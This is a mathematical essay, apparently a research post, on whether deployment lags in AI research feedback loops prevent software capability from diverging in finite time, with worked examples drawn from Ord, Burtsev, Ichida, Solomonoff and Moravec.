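|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5 | 3.3 |
| 2 | 57 | 13 |
| 3 | 7,400 | 70 |
| 3.5 | 44 million | 190 |
| 4 | – | 620 |
| 5 | – | 12,000 |
| 6 | – | 820,000 |

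The lag makes a large difference well before the date of divergence. For more than two and a half years, software with the half-year lag stays behind software that doubles steadily every six months, partly because the workforce doesn't grow in the first half-year. By the sixth year, it is doubling about every seven weeks, but each improvement still takes twenty-six weeks to reach use. Even then, the logarithm of A is multiplied by only about 1.2 per lag, because the factors that eventually become negligible still matter. The limiting figure of 1.5 is therefore a poor guide to the first few years in this example.

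### Burtsev's reproduction number

Burtsev (2026), in *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement*, studies a more general model in which a small gain in capability raises research productivity after a lag but also uses up some of the easier improvements. Burtsev divides the strength of the first effect by the strength of the second and calls the ratio a reproduction number, R, which resembles the number of people one infected person infects. Small gains grow from one development cycle to the next if R is above 1 and fade if it is below 1.

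Burtsev measures capability by the logarithm of the fall in the cost of a fixed set of tasks, which corresponds closely to the logarithm of A. In the software model, the strength of the feedback is λ and the rate at which research becomes harder is β, so R equals r. Burtsev also allows for losses between discovery and use, for example when an AI system's proposal fails an evaluation or its developers cannot run it safely. If λ/β is 1.5 but only 60% of the potential gain reaches use, R is 0.9 and small gains fade.

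The lag limits how fast gains can grow, even though it does not appear in R. Suppose that R is 1.5, β is 0.4 and software is improving at the initial rate in the worked example. Without a lag, a small lead in the logarithm of A would grow at a rate of 0.28 per year. A half-year lag reduces this to 0.20. Suppose next that adding many computers or researchers makes progress a hundred times as fast. The lag-free rate also rises a hundredfold, to about 28 per year, but the rate with the lag rises only to 0.78.

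Burtsev finds that the rate cannot exceed ln R divided by τ, however fast research becomes. Here that limit is 0.81 per year. At the limit, a lead is multiplied by R over each lag, which matches the long-run result for the logarithm of A in the software model. Doubling the limit would require halving the lag or raising the reproduction number from 1.5 to its square, 2.25.

Burtsev's calculation describes small deviations over a period in which the strength of the feedback and the difficulty of research hardly change. It therefore cannot by itself rule out divergence later on the path, but solving one lag at a time covers the whole path. R can also fall while the lag stays the same, and it eventually drops below 1 if research becomes ever harder near the limit of what a particular approach to AI can achieve.

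He also considers laboratories that learn from one another. An improvement at one can raise productivity at a second, whose results then help the first. The group can have a reproduction number above 1 even if each laboratory alone would have one below 1. Sharing could therefore accelerate progress, but it would not cause divergence in finite time if every transfer between laboratories and every deployment within one took at least some minimum time.

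### When part of the feedback has no lag

The proof needs one condition: whatever part of the feedback acts without a lag must not diverge by itself. Consider

A′(t) = A(t)^p A(t − τ)^s,

with s zero or positive and a past level of 1. During the first lag, the second factor is 1, which leaves A′ = A^p. If p is 2, this equation diverges at time 1. A lag of 2 cannot prevent that, because the lagged factor would not change until time 2. A shorter lag cannot prevent it either, since the lagged factor then rises and adds to the speed. The same holds, at a different date, for any p above 1. If p is 1 or less, the level cannot diverge within a single lag, and so it never diverges.

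*A note on blow-up solutions for a scalar differential equation* (2022) proves a general version for equations whose rate of change depends on the present level and the level one lag ago. If the equation can diverge when the lagged level is replaced with some constant, the original equation can diverge too. The converse also holds under certain conditions. In the software model, holding the lagged level constant makes the workforce constant, and a constant workforce's progress cannot diverge unless β is negative.

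Mathematicians have mostly studied cases in which the lag applies to a brake on growth. In *Blow-up results for some nonlinear delay differential equations* (2006), Ezzinbi and Jazar examined

y′(t) = |y(t)|^p − |y(t − τ)|^q.

The first term drives growth immediately, and the second slows it after a lag. *An "adaptive" approach to control explosive aphid populations* (2023) restates a condition for divergence: p must be larger than both q and 1, the starting level must be at least 1, and past levels must not be too high compared with it. For example, with p = 2, q = 1 and a past level of 2, the equation during the first lag is y′ = y² − 2. If the lag is at least about 0.62, the solution diverges at about that time, before the second term has responded to any of the growth.

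A lagged brake can even create an infinity that would not exist without the lag. Győri, Nakata and Röst (2017), in *Unbounded and blow-up solutions for a delay logistic equation with positive feedback*, consider a population that reinforces its own growth immediately, with strength α, but feels the effects of crowding one unit of time later:

x′(t) = r x(t)(1 + αx(t) − x(t − 1)).

In this equation r is the population's basic growth rate, not the returns to research. If crowding acted immediately, it would outweigh the reinforcement whenever α was below 1, and the population would settle at a finite size. With the lag, divergent solutions exist exactly when α is positive. The proof that they exist uses a past in which x was 1 for half a unit of time. The lagged term then cancels the 1 in the bracket and leaves x′ = rαx², so x diverges within half a unit if it starts high enough.

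Ishiwata, Ishiwata and Nakata (2018), in *Delay-induced blow-up in a limit-cycle oscillation model*, found the same effect in a system of two quantities that settles into a regular cycle when there is no lag. With any lag, however short, some starting histories diverge. The brake in this system is a past value multiplied by the square of the present distance from the origin. If the past value has the opposite sign to the present one, the brake pushes the system outwards, and the push gets stronger as the distance grows.

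Whether the software model can diverge therefore depends on which term has the lag. If labour responded immediately and the growing difficulty of ideas took effect late, the exponent on the present level would be 1 + λ, and the model could diverge for any positive λ, even with r far below 1. But ideas get harder to find as soon as researchers make a discovery, so the lag belongs on the labour term.

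Some feedback from labour, such as a change that makes an existing model cheaper to run, may have a lag so short that a modeller would be tempted to leave the lag out. Suppose that λ splits into an exponent μ (mu) on the present software level and λ − μ on the lagged level. The total exponent on the present level is 1 + μ − β, so the model can diverge only if μ is greater than β. With λ = 0.6 and β = 0.4, a μ of 0.3 is too small, even though it is half of λ and r is 1.5. A μ of 0.5 would be enough for divergence, however long the lag on the rest of the feedback.

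## How fast would lags have to shrink for divergence to return?

A minimum lag keeps the software level finite because only finitely many rounds of improvement can end before any given date. But better software might shorten the rounds, for example by speeding up training runs and tests. If the rounds have no minimum length and shrink fast enough, infinitely many can fit into a finite time.

### Ord's theorem

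A theorem in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* gives the exact condition for rounds of changing length. Let Tₙ be the generation time of the nth round, and let ΔAₙ be the finite amount that the round adds to the software level when it ends. The level diverges in finite time exactly when

T₁ + T₂ + T₃ + … is finite, and

ΔA₁ + ΔA₂ + ΔA₃ + … is infinite.

These conditions are enough for divergence. Suppose the generation times add up to five years. Because the gains have an infinite sum, the software passes any given level after a finite number of rounds, all of which end within the five years. The software therefore diverges by the end of year five.

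Both conditions are also necessary. If the generation times have an infinite sum, only finitely many rounds can end before any given date, and each adds a finite amount. If the gains have a finite sum, software can never exceed its starting level plus that sum, even after infinitely many rounds.

Each generation includes a deployment lag and a search for the next improvement, so both must shrink towards zero for the generation times to have a finite sum.

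### Fast enough and too slow

Lags that shrink towards zero are not enough for divergence to return. Suppose that the first round takes a year, the second half a year, the third a third of a year, and the nth 1/n years. The third and fourth rounds together take more than half a year, as do the next four, and the eight after those. This pattern continues without end, so the total time is infinite. About 12,000 rounds end within ten years and about 270 million within twenty, but only a finite number end by any given date. The software level therefore does not diverge in finite time, even if, as Ord imagines, each round multiplies it by 2^A, where A is the level at the start of the round.

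If the nth round instead takes 1/n² years, infinitely many rounds take about 1.64 years in total, so the software level diverges in finite time even if each round adds only 1. After n rounds, the level is about n and about 1/n years remain before divergence. The level is therefore roughly 1 divided by the time remaining, which is hyperbolic growth.

Generation times that shrink by a fixed percentage each round also have a finite sum. If the first round takes six months and each later one is 10% shorter, the total is 6 + 5.4 + 4.86 + … = 6 ÷ 0.1 = 60 months. With a reduction of 5% per round the total is 120 months, and with 20% it is 30. But this assumption soon requires very short rounds. With the 10% reduction, a round takes less than a day after 50 rounds and about seven minutes after 100.

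Such a series is easy to fit to a few historical dates. *An overview of models of technological singularity* (Sandberg, 2009) describes an equation by Gerald Hawkins, based on five data points, for the dates of fundamental shifts in human thinking. Each interval was a quarter of the one before, and the dates converged on 2053.

The rounds can also have random lengths, as in a model that Li and colleagues study. If r is above 1 and all improvements are the same size, the average wait for an improvement shrinks by a fixed factor each time, and the waits have a finite sum with probability 1. If r is 1 or less, the model never diverges. With the values that Li and colleagues chose for illustration, the first wait averages 4.5 months and each improvement doubles the software level. Each average wait is then about 24% shorter than the previous one, and the expected time to divergence is 19 months.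 This model has no deployment lag, and adding a fixed one would again keep the level finite.

### Solomonoff's and Moravec's models

Solomonoff (1985), in *The time scale of artificial intelligence*, modelled what would happen once AI systems could do computer science. Let S be the size of the computer science community, including both people and AI systems, with the original human community as 1. Let x be the amount of computing power that a dollar buys, starting at 1, and let R be the rate of spending on AI. The equations are

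dS/dt = Rx,

d(ln x)/dt = kS.

In the first equation, the same spending adds more artificial researchers as computers become cheaper. In the second, a larger community makes computers cheaper faster. The constant k is ln 2 ÷ 4, or about 0.173 per year, so a community of size 1 doubles the computing power per dollar every four years and a community of size 2 does so every two years. Together, the equations give

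dS/dt = k(S² − 1)/2 + R.

Because of the square, S diverges whenever R is positive. If R is 1, a year's spending at the starting price buys as much research capacity as the whole human community has, and S diverges after about 4.5 years. With a tenth of that spending it takes 11 years, and with a hundredth it takes 21. The original paper gives figures about a tenth of a year longer. Solomonoff took the infinity as a sign that the equations would break down, but he still thought growth of at least a hundredfold in the 11 years was very likely.

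These equations contain no lag. A dollar spent today adds researchers today, and those researchers make computers cheaper today. If every advance took even a week to reach the computers that researchers use, S would be finite on every date.

In Ord's retelling, which is the better-known version, successive doublings take 2 years, 1 year, half a year and so on. It replaces the instant feedback with separate rounds whose lengths have a finite sum, so it satisfies the theorem. It also makes the AI researchers faster, whereas spending in the original equations buys more of them. The rounds can keep halving only if every step in producing a faster computer, including chip manufacture, speeds up as much as the researchers do. Ord accepts that there are practical limits to how quickly this could happen.

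The computer scientist and novelist Vernor Vinge argued in 1993 that intelligent machines would create still more intelligent ones in ever shorter times, but he gave no equations. The roboticist Hans Moravec supplied some in *Simple Equations for Vinge's Technological Singularity* (1999). He let W be the world's knowledge and V the speed of its computers, and assumed that computers produce knowledge at a rate proportional to V. In suitable units, the nth unit of knowledge then takes about time 1/V to produce, where V is the computers' speed when W = n.

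If V equals W, the nth unit of knowledge takes a time of about 1/n and knowledge grows exponentially without diverging, but if V equals W², the nth unit takes about 1/n² and knowledge diverges. V could equal W² if the power of each computer and the number of computers both grew in proportion to knowledge. Moravec had first assumed that V is e^W, because independent inventions can multiply one another's effects. He came to regard this as too optimistic, since new knowledge often makes old knowledge obsolete, and was surprised that knowledge still diverged under a much weaker assumption.

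*SIMPLER Equations for Vinge's Technological Singularity* (2003) looks for the point where divergence begins. The equation dx/dt = x^1.01, starting from 1, diverges at time 100. With x(1 + log x) on the right, x never diverges, as with the earlier rule A log A. Ord restates the threshold in terms of generations of computers. If the time for a round is inversely proportional to the speed of the computers, divergence requires the nth generation to be faster than the first by a factor that grows faster than n, n log n, n log n log(log n), and every further product in this sequence. Growth therefore diverges if the nth generation is n^1.01 times as fast as the first, but not if it is n times as fast, although the hundredth generation is only 105 times as fast in the first case and 100 times in the second.

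Moravec's equations assume that the time needed for each new piece of knowledge keeps falling as computers speed up. One version adds people who work at a steady pace, so knowledge grows at a rate of 1 + V, where 1 is the people's contribution and V is the computers'. The computers never have to wait for the people. If every new piece of knowledge also needed a week of human checking before the computers could use it, faster computers would shorten the other steps but not that week.

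### A lag with two parts

A simple way to represent this is to divide the deployment lag into two parts:

τ = τ₀ + c/A.

The first part, τ₀, is the same at every software level. It could be the human check, or a physical experiment that better software can't speed up. The second part gets shorter as software improves, and c is its length when A is 1.

Any positive τ₀ is a minimum lag, so it prevents divergence however small c is and however large the gains are.

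For example, suppose c is 180 days, τ₀ is one day, and each round doubles the software level. For simplicity, assume researchers find each improvement as soon as they deploy the last. Without τ₀, the rounds take 180, 90, 45 days and so on, and the level diverges on day 360.

| Multiple of starting level | Day reached without the fixed part | Day reached with a fixed part of one day |
|---|---|---|
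| 2 | 180 | 181 |
| 32 | 349 | 354 |
| about 1,000 | 359.6 | 369.6 |
| about 1 million | 360, less half a minute | 380 |
| about 1 billion | 360, less a thirtieth of a second | 390 |
| every finite level | 360 | never |

The fixed part makes up about half a per cent of the first round and delays the 32-fold increase by only five days. By day 380, however, it makes up almost all of each round, and from then on software doubles about once a day.

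The same reasoning applies when a round consists of several steps in sequence. Suppose training time halves each round, but testing time falls only as 1/n. The total testing time is then infinite, so the software level never diverges, however fast training becomes.

If τ₀ is zero, divergence in finite time depends on how quickly A rises from round to round. If each round adds 1, A is roughly n, so the lag c/A falls as 1/n, which is too slow for divergence. Doubling A each round halves the lag, which is fast enough. With doubling, even a lag proportional to A^(−0.1) would shrink fast enough, since it would fall by about 7% per round. A lag proportional to 1/log A would not, because log A rises by the same amount each round and the lag again falls as 1/n.

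### Lags that change continuously

Where improvements enter use continuously, a changing lag turns the earlier delay equation into

A′(t) = f(A(t − τ(t))).

The software in use at time t was invented τ(t) earlier, where the lag τ(t) can vary. If the lag stays above some positive minimum up to a given date, A is still finite on that date, by the fixed-lag proof. A can therefore diverge only if the lag comes arbitrarily close to zero before the date of divergence.

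For example, the squaring rule, A′(t) = A(t − τ)², can be solved exactly when the lag τ is 4/A years. In this case τ₀ is zero, and the lag halves whenever the software level doubles. If the level followed the curve 4/(4 − t) over the four years before t = 0, it continues along that curve and diverges at year four.

| Years from start | Software level | Lag in years | Level of the software in use | Speed of progress per year |
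|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 4 | 0.5 | 0.25 |
| 2 | 2 | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| 3 | 4 | 1 | 2 | 4 |
| 3.5 | 8 | 0.5 | 4 | 16 |
| 3.75 | 16 | 0.25 | 8 | 64 |

The lag always equals the time remaining until divergence, and the software in use always has half the level of the newest software. Without a lag, the same rule would take the level from 1 to infinity in one year. With the lag, the level still diverges, but three years later.

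A lag that shrinks to zero too slowly prevents divergence. Under the squaring rule, one example is a lag equal to the square root of the time remaining until some date, with both measured in years. With a hundredth of a year left, the lag is still a tenth of a year, and with a ten-thousandth left, it is a hundredth. The software in use is then so old compared with the time left that its squared level adds too little, and A is still finite when the date arrives. A rule that rises more steeply than the square might allow divergence even if the lag falls more slowly, so the continuous version does not separate the lags from the gains as neatly as Ord's theorem does. Ichida notes that mathematicians do not yet fully understand how solutions of delay equations diverge.

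### Shorter rounds or larger gains?

Ord concludes that divergence depends almost entirely on shortening the rounds, because the gains don't have to grow as long as they don't shrink too quickly. This follows from the theorem, but the theorem treats the length of each round and its gain as separate inputs, whereas in the example with a lag of c/A, larger gains made later rounds shorter. The size of the gains therefore determined whether the generation times had a finite sum.

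Shortening a round can also reduce its gain, since researchers have less time to find improvements. Suppose the first round takes six months and raises the software level by 50%, and each later round is 10% shorter. If every round still adds 50%, the level diverges after 60 months. If the percentage gain falls in proportion to the length of the round, infinitely many rounds still fit into the 60 months, but together they multiply the level by only about 87. In Solomonoff's model, as Ord retells it, and in Moravec's, the gain per round stays the same because faster researchers or computers do the same amount of work in less time. A laboratory that released new models more often without speeding up its research would not keep the same gain per round.

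Even where the theorem applies, it gives little guidance on which of two processes will be ahead on a particular date. Suppose two laboratories both start with software at level 1. The first quadruples its level every round, and each round takes six months. The second adds 1 to its level every round. Its first round takes six months, and each later round is 10% shorter than the one before.

| Month | Fixed six-month rounds, each quadruples the level | Shrinking rounds, each adds 1 |
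|---|---|---|
| 24 | 256 | 5 |
| 48 | 65,536 | 16 |
| 54 | 262,144 | 22 |
| 59 | 262,144 | 39 |
| 60 | about 1 million | infinite |

Only the second laboratory's software diverges, but it is far behind the first's for almost all of the five years. When the second laboratory's rounds have shrunk to one second, its software level is still only about 160. It overtakes the first laboratory so close to month 60 that the time left, written in seconds, has almost 12,000 zeros after the decimal point.

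Larger gains can therefore make up for longer rounds over any period that matters in practice. Burtsev's upper limit on the growth of small gains, ln R divided by τ, allows a similar trade, but the logarithm makes it increasingly hard to raise the limit through R alone. If the reproduction number R starts at 1.5, raising the limit tenfold requires either cutting the lag to one-tenth or increasing R to about 58.

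## Must every lag vanish, or only the shortest?

A lag that shrinks to zero fast enough allows divergence, but in the examples so far, every improvement had the same lag at any given moment. A laboratory's computers may run research software of many ages. The average age could then stay at several months while a few computers always ran software that was almost new.

### A fixed average without a minimum

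Suppose a laboratory updates its computers one at a time, at random moments, and installs the newest software in full each time. If each computer waits an average of 90 days for an update, the average age of the software in use is also 90 days. About 1% of the computers run software less than a day old, and 5% run software more than 270 days old. This pattern is called an exponential distribution. It has no minimum age, because some share of the computers, however small, always runs software newer than any given age.

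Research labour now depends on the average software level across all the computers. Call this deployed level D, and let τ be the average lag. The software model becomes

A′(t) = k D(t)^λ A(t)^(1 − β).

Calculating D directly would require the whole history of A, weighted by how many computers still run each vintage. A second equation avoids this. In a short time dt, a fraction dt/τ of the computers receive an update, which lifts them on average from level D to level A. So

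D′(t) = (A(t) − D(t))/τ.

Mathematicians call this replacement the linear chain trick. It turns an equation that depends on past values into two ordinary differential equations, in which the past matters only through the starting value of D.

### What Ichida proved

Ichida used the trick to study u′ = v^p, where u is a level and v is its exponentially weighted memory. If p is above 1, u diverges in finite time for any average lag, any memory strength and any positive, bounded past. The average lag does not fall, even just before the divergence. Near the divergence, u is roughly proportional to the time remaining raised to the power −(p + 1)/(p − 1). Without a lag, the power is −1/(p − 1). For p = 2, the powers are −3 with the lag and −1 without it.

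A theorem in Ichida's *Criteria for memory-induced blow-up in distributed delay differential equations* (2026) implies that the equation with memory cannot diverge earlier than the same equation without a lag, provided that the remembered level does not start above the present one. Ichida describes the steeper curve as an acceleration, but this is true only of its shape close to the divergence.

The term "memory-induced blow-up" can also mislead. Ichida uses it when the equation diverges with memory but not when the remembered quantity is zero, which in the software model would mean a laboratory with no research labour. Ichida also shows that, under mild conditions, the lagged equation diverges only if an equation with the same strength of memory but no lag does, so the lag does not cause the divergence.

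The second paper also covers u′ = u^m v^p, with p positive, and finds that solutions diverge exactly when m + p > 1. The software model has this form, with m = 1 − β and p = λ, so the condition is λ > β, or r > 1. An exponentially distributed lag therefore leaves the threshold the same as with no lag.

One half of this result is easy to confirm. If D starts no higher than A, it stays no higher, because an average of past levels cannot exceed the newest level while A is rising. Growth is then no faster than in the lag-free model, which does not diverge when r is 1 or less. For the other half, Ichida finds a lower bound on D that rises with A. With that bound, the integral for the climbing time is finite when r is above 1. The paper is a preprint, and Ichida acknowledges using Anthropic's model Claude to present the main theorem and its proof, so independent checks are welcome.

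### Matching powers

Neither paper gives the shape of the curve for the software model, but we can find it with a short calculation. Let R be the time remaining until divergence, and suppose that A is proportional to R^(−x) and D to R^(−y) when R is small.

Differentiating raises each power by one, so A′ is proportional to R^(−x − 1) and D′ to R^(−y − 1). Close to the end, A is far larger than D, so D′ is roughly A/τ. Matching the powers gives

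y + 1 = x.

The software equation gives

x + 1 = λy + (1 − β)x.

Substituting x − 1 for y and solving,

x = (1 + λ)/(λ − β).

A therefore grows as the time remaining to the power −(1 + λ)/(λ − β). Without a lag, the power is −1/(λ − β).

Matching powers gives a consistent form for the solution but does not prove that the solution takes that form. The result agrees with Ichida's theorems at three points. The exponent is positive only if λ exceeds β, which is the proven threshold. Setting β to 1 and λ to p turns the model into u′ = v^p and gives the proven exponent, (p + 1)/(p − 1). The calculation also makes D proportional to A^((1 + β)/(1 + λ)), the same power of A as in the lower bound Ichida uses.

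The table uses λ = 0.6 and β = 0.4, as in the earlier example. The middle column comes from solving the two equations numerically, with an average lag of half a year and a past level of 1.

| Years from start | No lag | Exponential lags averaging half a year | Every lag exactly half a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5 | 3.6 | 3.3 |
| 2 | 57 | 16 | 13 |
| 3 | 7,400 | 120 | 70 |
| 4 | – | 2,100 | 620 |
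| 5 | – | 330,000 | 12,000 |
| about 6 | – | infinite | 820,000 |

The last two columns have the same average lag, but only the middle one diverges. The difference comes from the few computers running very new software. Ten days before the divergence, half of all research labour comes from software less than about a day old, which runs on roughly 0.6% of the computers. One day before, half comes from software less than two and a half hours old. Although the average lag across computers never changes, the typical lag for a unit of research labour shrinks in proportion to the time remaining. The result is therefore consistent with Ord's theorem, in which divergence requires the time round the loop to approach zero.

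### Several stages in a row

An exponential lag has an odd feature: the most common age is zero. Real updates usually pass through several steps, such as a trial on small models, a training run and a round of tests. If each of n steps takes an exponentially distributed time averaging τ/n, the total lag still averages τ, but very short totals become rarer because every step has to be short at once. The corresponding equations form a chain, in which each stage follows the one before it:

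D₁′ = n(A − D₁)/τ, D₂′ = n(D₁ − D₂)/τ, and so on up to Dₙ,

and labour depends on Dₙ. As *Time Is Of The Essence* (2020) sets out, the standard deviation of such a lag is its average divided by √n. With one stage the spread is as large as the average, with four it is half as large, and with a hundred it is a tenth.

In the power-matching calculation, each stage lowers the exponent by one, so the last stage has exponent x − n. The software equation then gives

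x = (1 + nλ)/(λ − β).

The threshold is still r > 1 for every n. In the worked example, the exponent rises from 5 without a lag to 8 with one stage, 11 with two and 35 with ten. The time to divergence increases from 3.6 years without a lag to about 6 with one stage and just under 7 with two.

As the number of stages n grows, the lags concentrate around their average, and *Ergodicity analysis and antithetic integral control* (2018) shows that they tend to a single fixed lag. The model with a fixed lag is finite on every date, so the date of divergence must eventually move past any given year as n increases. It moves slowly, though. In this example, each further doubling of n postpones divergence by a little under a year.

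Ichida's proofs cover only one stage. For several, there is a theorem about a closely related equation, in which the lag falls between doing research and gaining from it. Appleby and Patterson (2017), in *Blow-up and superexponential growth in superlinear Volterra equations*, study

x′(t) = ∫ w(t − s) f(x(s)) ds, taken from time 0 to t,

where f(x) is the research done at level x and w(s) describes how much of its benefit arrives after a lag of s. If f is a power above 1 and some benefit starts to flow at once, so that w(0) is positive, x always diverges. The rest of w makes no difference to whether this happens, so most of the benefit could take a century to arrive. A theorem by Hermann Brunner and Zhanwen Yang, which Appleby and Patterson quote, extends the result to lags with any number of stages.

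The same theorem shows that stages do matter when returns are close to the threshold. Consider the rule f(A) = A (log A)^q. Without a lag, A diverges if q is above 1. With one stage, q must be above 2, and with n stages it must be above n + 1. Each stage therefore widens the range of q that gives super-exponential growth without divergence. A lag also slows growth considerably within this range. Under the rule A log A, the logarithm of A grows exponentially without a lag, but only as the square of time with one stage.

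### Adding a minimum

However many stages there are, the distribution still includes some lags close to zero. Steele, Keane and Krauskopf (2026), in *A distributed-delay model for the El Niño Southern Oscillation*, explain why this is wrong for many physical processes. In their model, a disturbance in the eastern Pacific sends waves west across the ocean, and they reflect and return to change the temperature in the east. The waves spread out, so the signal arrives over a range of times, but none of it can arrive before the fastest wave. The model represents the lag as a minimum of 0.35 years followed by three stages, with an average lag of 0.55 years.

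With a minimum lag, the first stage in the chain of equations follows A(t − τ₀), the software level one minimum lag ago, instead of the present level A(t). Steele and colleagues note that the system can then no longer be reduced to ordinary differential equations alone, because one fixed lag remains. In the software model, that fixed lag is enough to rule out divergence, which can be shown by solving the equation one lag at a time. A minimum of one day would have little effect on the first few years of the worked example. It would start to matter a week or two before the model without a minimum diverges, when the newest software is doing most of the research.

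This can mislead modellers who approximate the lag distribution. *On Erlang ODE approximations of differential equations with distributed time delays* (2025) proposes approximating a wide class of lag distributions with mixtures of stages, because ordinary differential equations are easier to solve. The approximate solutions approach the true one as the mixture improves, but every such mixture contains arbitrarily short lags. If the real lag has a minimum and r is above 1, the approximation can therefore diverge at some late date even though the true solution never does.

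### If only some improvements are fast

So far, each update has included every discovery already made, so a computer updated a minute ago lacks only the last minute's work. Suppose instead that each discovery is deployed separately and that their gains multiply. A better training method might take months to deploy, while a better way to schedule tasks takes an hour. The deployed level is then the product of the gains that have arrived, and a few that arrive very quickly cannot make up for those still missing.

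Ichida's equations do not describe this case, but a direct argument settles it. The software level cannot diverge if there is some positive length of time after invention, however short, within which at most 1/r of the gains reach use. Gains here are measured on a logarithmic scale, so that every doubling counts equally.

To see why, suppose that discoveries made during any period of that length multiply A by a factor g. At most 1/r of this gain reaches use before the period ends, so the deployed level grows by a factor of at most g^(1/r). This speeds up research by a factor of at most g^(λ/r), which equals g^β. But the same discoveries make further ideas harder to find, which divides the growth rate by g^β. The two effects cancel at best, so discoveries made within the period cannot raise the growth rate. Earlier discoveries may still reach use during the period and raise it, but only by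 a finite amount. A is therefore finite at the end of the period, and the same argument applies to the next one.

If r is 1.5, more than two-thirds of the gains would have to arrive with lags that approach zero. The share is more than five-sixths if r is 1.2, Forethought's central estimate, and more than a third if r is 3. This agrees with the earlier result for a partly instantaneous feedback loop, where the instantaneous part had to be strong enough to diverge by itself.

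Exponential lags fail this test. If they average 90 days, it takes 99 days for two-thirds of the gains to reach use, so A cannot diverge within any period of 99 days. Growth is still very fast when r is above 1, because the logarithm of A eventually grows exponentially, much like a population in which each member leaves r offspring. *Branching under First-Passage Resetting* (2026) gives a formula for the growth rate of such a population. The rate is (ln r)/τ for a fixed lag, the same as Burtsev's limit, and (r − 1)/τ for exponential lags. With r at 1.5 and an average lag of half a year, the variation in exponential lags raises the rate from 0.81 to 1 per year, but in this version of the model it does not make A diverge in finite time.

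Whether it is enough for only the shortest lags to vanish therefore depends on how much of the progress so far is included in the software that is deployed fastest. If the newest software always contains nearly everything discovered so far, growth can diverge even if a shrinking fraction of the computers runs it. But if the quick improvements are only one ingredient among several, the lags have to vanish for a fixed share of all progress.

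### Loops that run side by side

In *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, Ord describes feedback loops in AI research that range from seconds to decades. The shortest involve scaffolds, the programs around a model that give it tools, instructions and a way to keep notes. An AI agent can rewrite its scaffold and start using the new version within seconds. The loop for post-training, which adjusts a model after its main training run, is longer, and the loop for pretraining, the main run itself, takes months. Designing a successor to today's most advanced method of printing chips could take decades, but software-only growth doesn't include that loop.

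Ord argues that slow loops still matter even though some loops last only seconds, because the fastest loops affect only a tiny part of what makes AI systems better at research. An agent that keeps redesigning its own scaffold would probably make some gains, but it would soon run out of them without a change to the underlying model.

Suppose scaffold gains are limited, so that the best possible scaffold makes a given model ten times as productive, and that a new model takes at least three months to train. Even if the agent rewrites its scaffold a million times a day, the software level never exceeds ten times the level of the bare model. The bare model improves only through a loop with a minimum lag, so its level is finite on every date, and the software level is therefore finite too. This holds even if the limit rises with each new model, as long as it is finite for each one.

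This is Ord's judgement about what seems likely, not a measurement. In one METR run, an AI agent soon used up its easy gains, which fits the pattern but is weak evidence. The argument would also weaken if improvements moved from the slow loops to the fast ones. Ord's list of loops includes AI systems that fine-tune their own weights, the numbers that training sets inside a model. If small edits to the weights could one day deliver what now takes a full training run, fast loops would no longer be limited to changing the scaffold, and their gains might last much longer.

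Even then, its lag would have a minimum. Software cannot help with research until a computer has run it, and every step of a computation takes some time. Researchers must also test the new version on enough tasks to tell a real improvement from a lucky result. Better software can reduce the number of steps in this test, but not below one. Ord expects each loop to meet such a constraint, although continued improvement might first shorten the loop by a large factor. The exponential distribution has no minimum lag above zero, and the infinity in Ichida's equations depends on the computers with extremely short lags. If the average lag is 90 days, about one computer in eight million would run software less than a second old, and a smaller but still positive share would run software less than a billionth of a second old.

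## How fast is growth once lags stop shrinking?

A minimum lag keeps the software level finite at every date, but growth can still be extremely fast. Its speed depends on how short the improvement loops become before they stop shrinking and how much each loop adds.

### Putting a floor under the loops

Suppose each loop doubles the software level A, and the loops take 24, 12, 6, 3, 1.5 months and so on, as in Ord's retelling of Solomonoff's model. The loops take 48 months in total, so A diverges at month 48. Now suppose the loops shorten in the same way until they reach a floor, and every later loop takes that long.

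| Month | No floor | One-month floor | Three-month floor | Twelve-month floor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 36 | 4 | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| 45 | 16 | 16 | 16 | 4 |
| 48 | infinite | 64 | 32 | 8 |
| 60 | – | 262,144 | 512 | 16 |
| 72 | – | about 1 billion | 8,192 | 32 |
| Growth per year at the floor | – | 4,096-fold | 16-fold | twofold |

If each loop multiplies A by g and the floor is m months, A grows by a factor of g^(12/m) per year. Halving the floor squares this yearly growth factor. With g = 2, A grows 16-fold per year at a three-month floor and 256-fold at a six-week floor. At a one-day floor, A would multiply each year by a number with 110 digits, and something else would certainly stop the growth first. A twelve-month floor only doubles the starting growth rate.

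The floor takes effect only when a loop would otherwise be shorter than it. With a one-month floor, A follows the divergent path until it reaches 32 at month 46.5, after which it grows at a constant rate. Data from the first 46 months would fit the divergent curve perfectly, although the real process never diverges.

These rates also depend on A doubling in every loop. If each loop added 1 to A instead, A would rise by only 12 a year with a one-month floor.

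### Ord's phases

In *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, Ord expects a floor on the generation time to divide an intelligence explosion into phases. At first people do the research, and A grows exponentially at human speed. As AI systems take over more of the work, the generation time shortens and the growth rate rises, so growth is super-exponential. Once research is fully automated and the generation time reaches its floor, A grows exponentially again, at machine speed. Finally, A levels off as it approaches a ceiling.

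The machine-speed phase is exponential only if each loop improves A by the same proportion. Ord finds this plausible but also allows for other patterns.

Research could become dangerously fast without any lasting acceleration. Ord considers a case in which automation makes progress ten times as fast but doesn't otherwise change the curve, so each year brings what used to be a decade of progress. If software doubled every 24 months before automation, it doubled five times in a decade, growing 32-fold. With a floor of 2.4 months on the doubling time, it can grow that much in one year.

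He is concerned that AI capabilities would advance faster than safety research, deliberation inside companies and society's ability to respond. Each new model would also be a bigger step up from the last, leaving fewer chances to learn from the faults of intermediate systems. A developer three months behind the leader would trail by as much progress as used to take two and a half years.

### When the gains per loop change

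Better software may also change how much each loop adds. Suppose the loops have reached a three-month floor and the first loop at that floor doubles A. The table compares a constant gain per loop, measured in doublings, with gains that grow or shrink by 20% each loop.

| Year at the floor | One doubling per loop | 20% more doublings each loop | 20% fewer doublings each loop |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 16-fold | 41-fold | 8-fold |
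| Second | 16-fold | 2,200-fold | 2.3-fold |
| Third | 16-fold | 9 million-fold | 1.4-fold |

With growing gains, A keeps accelerating even though every loop takes three months, so it does not follow a machine-speed exponential. The software model with a fixed lag eventually behaves in much the same way when r is 1.2. With shrinking gains, A never exceeds 32 times the level it had on reaching the floor, however long the process runs.

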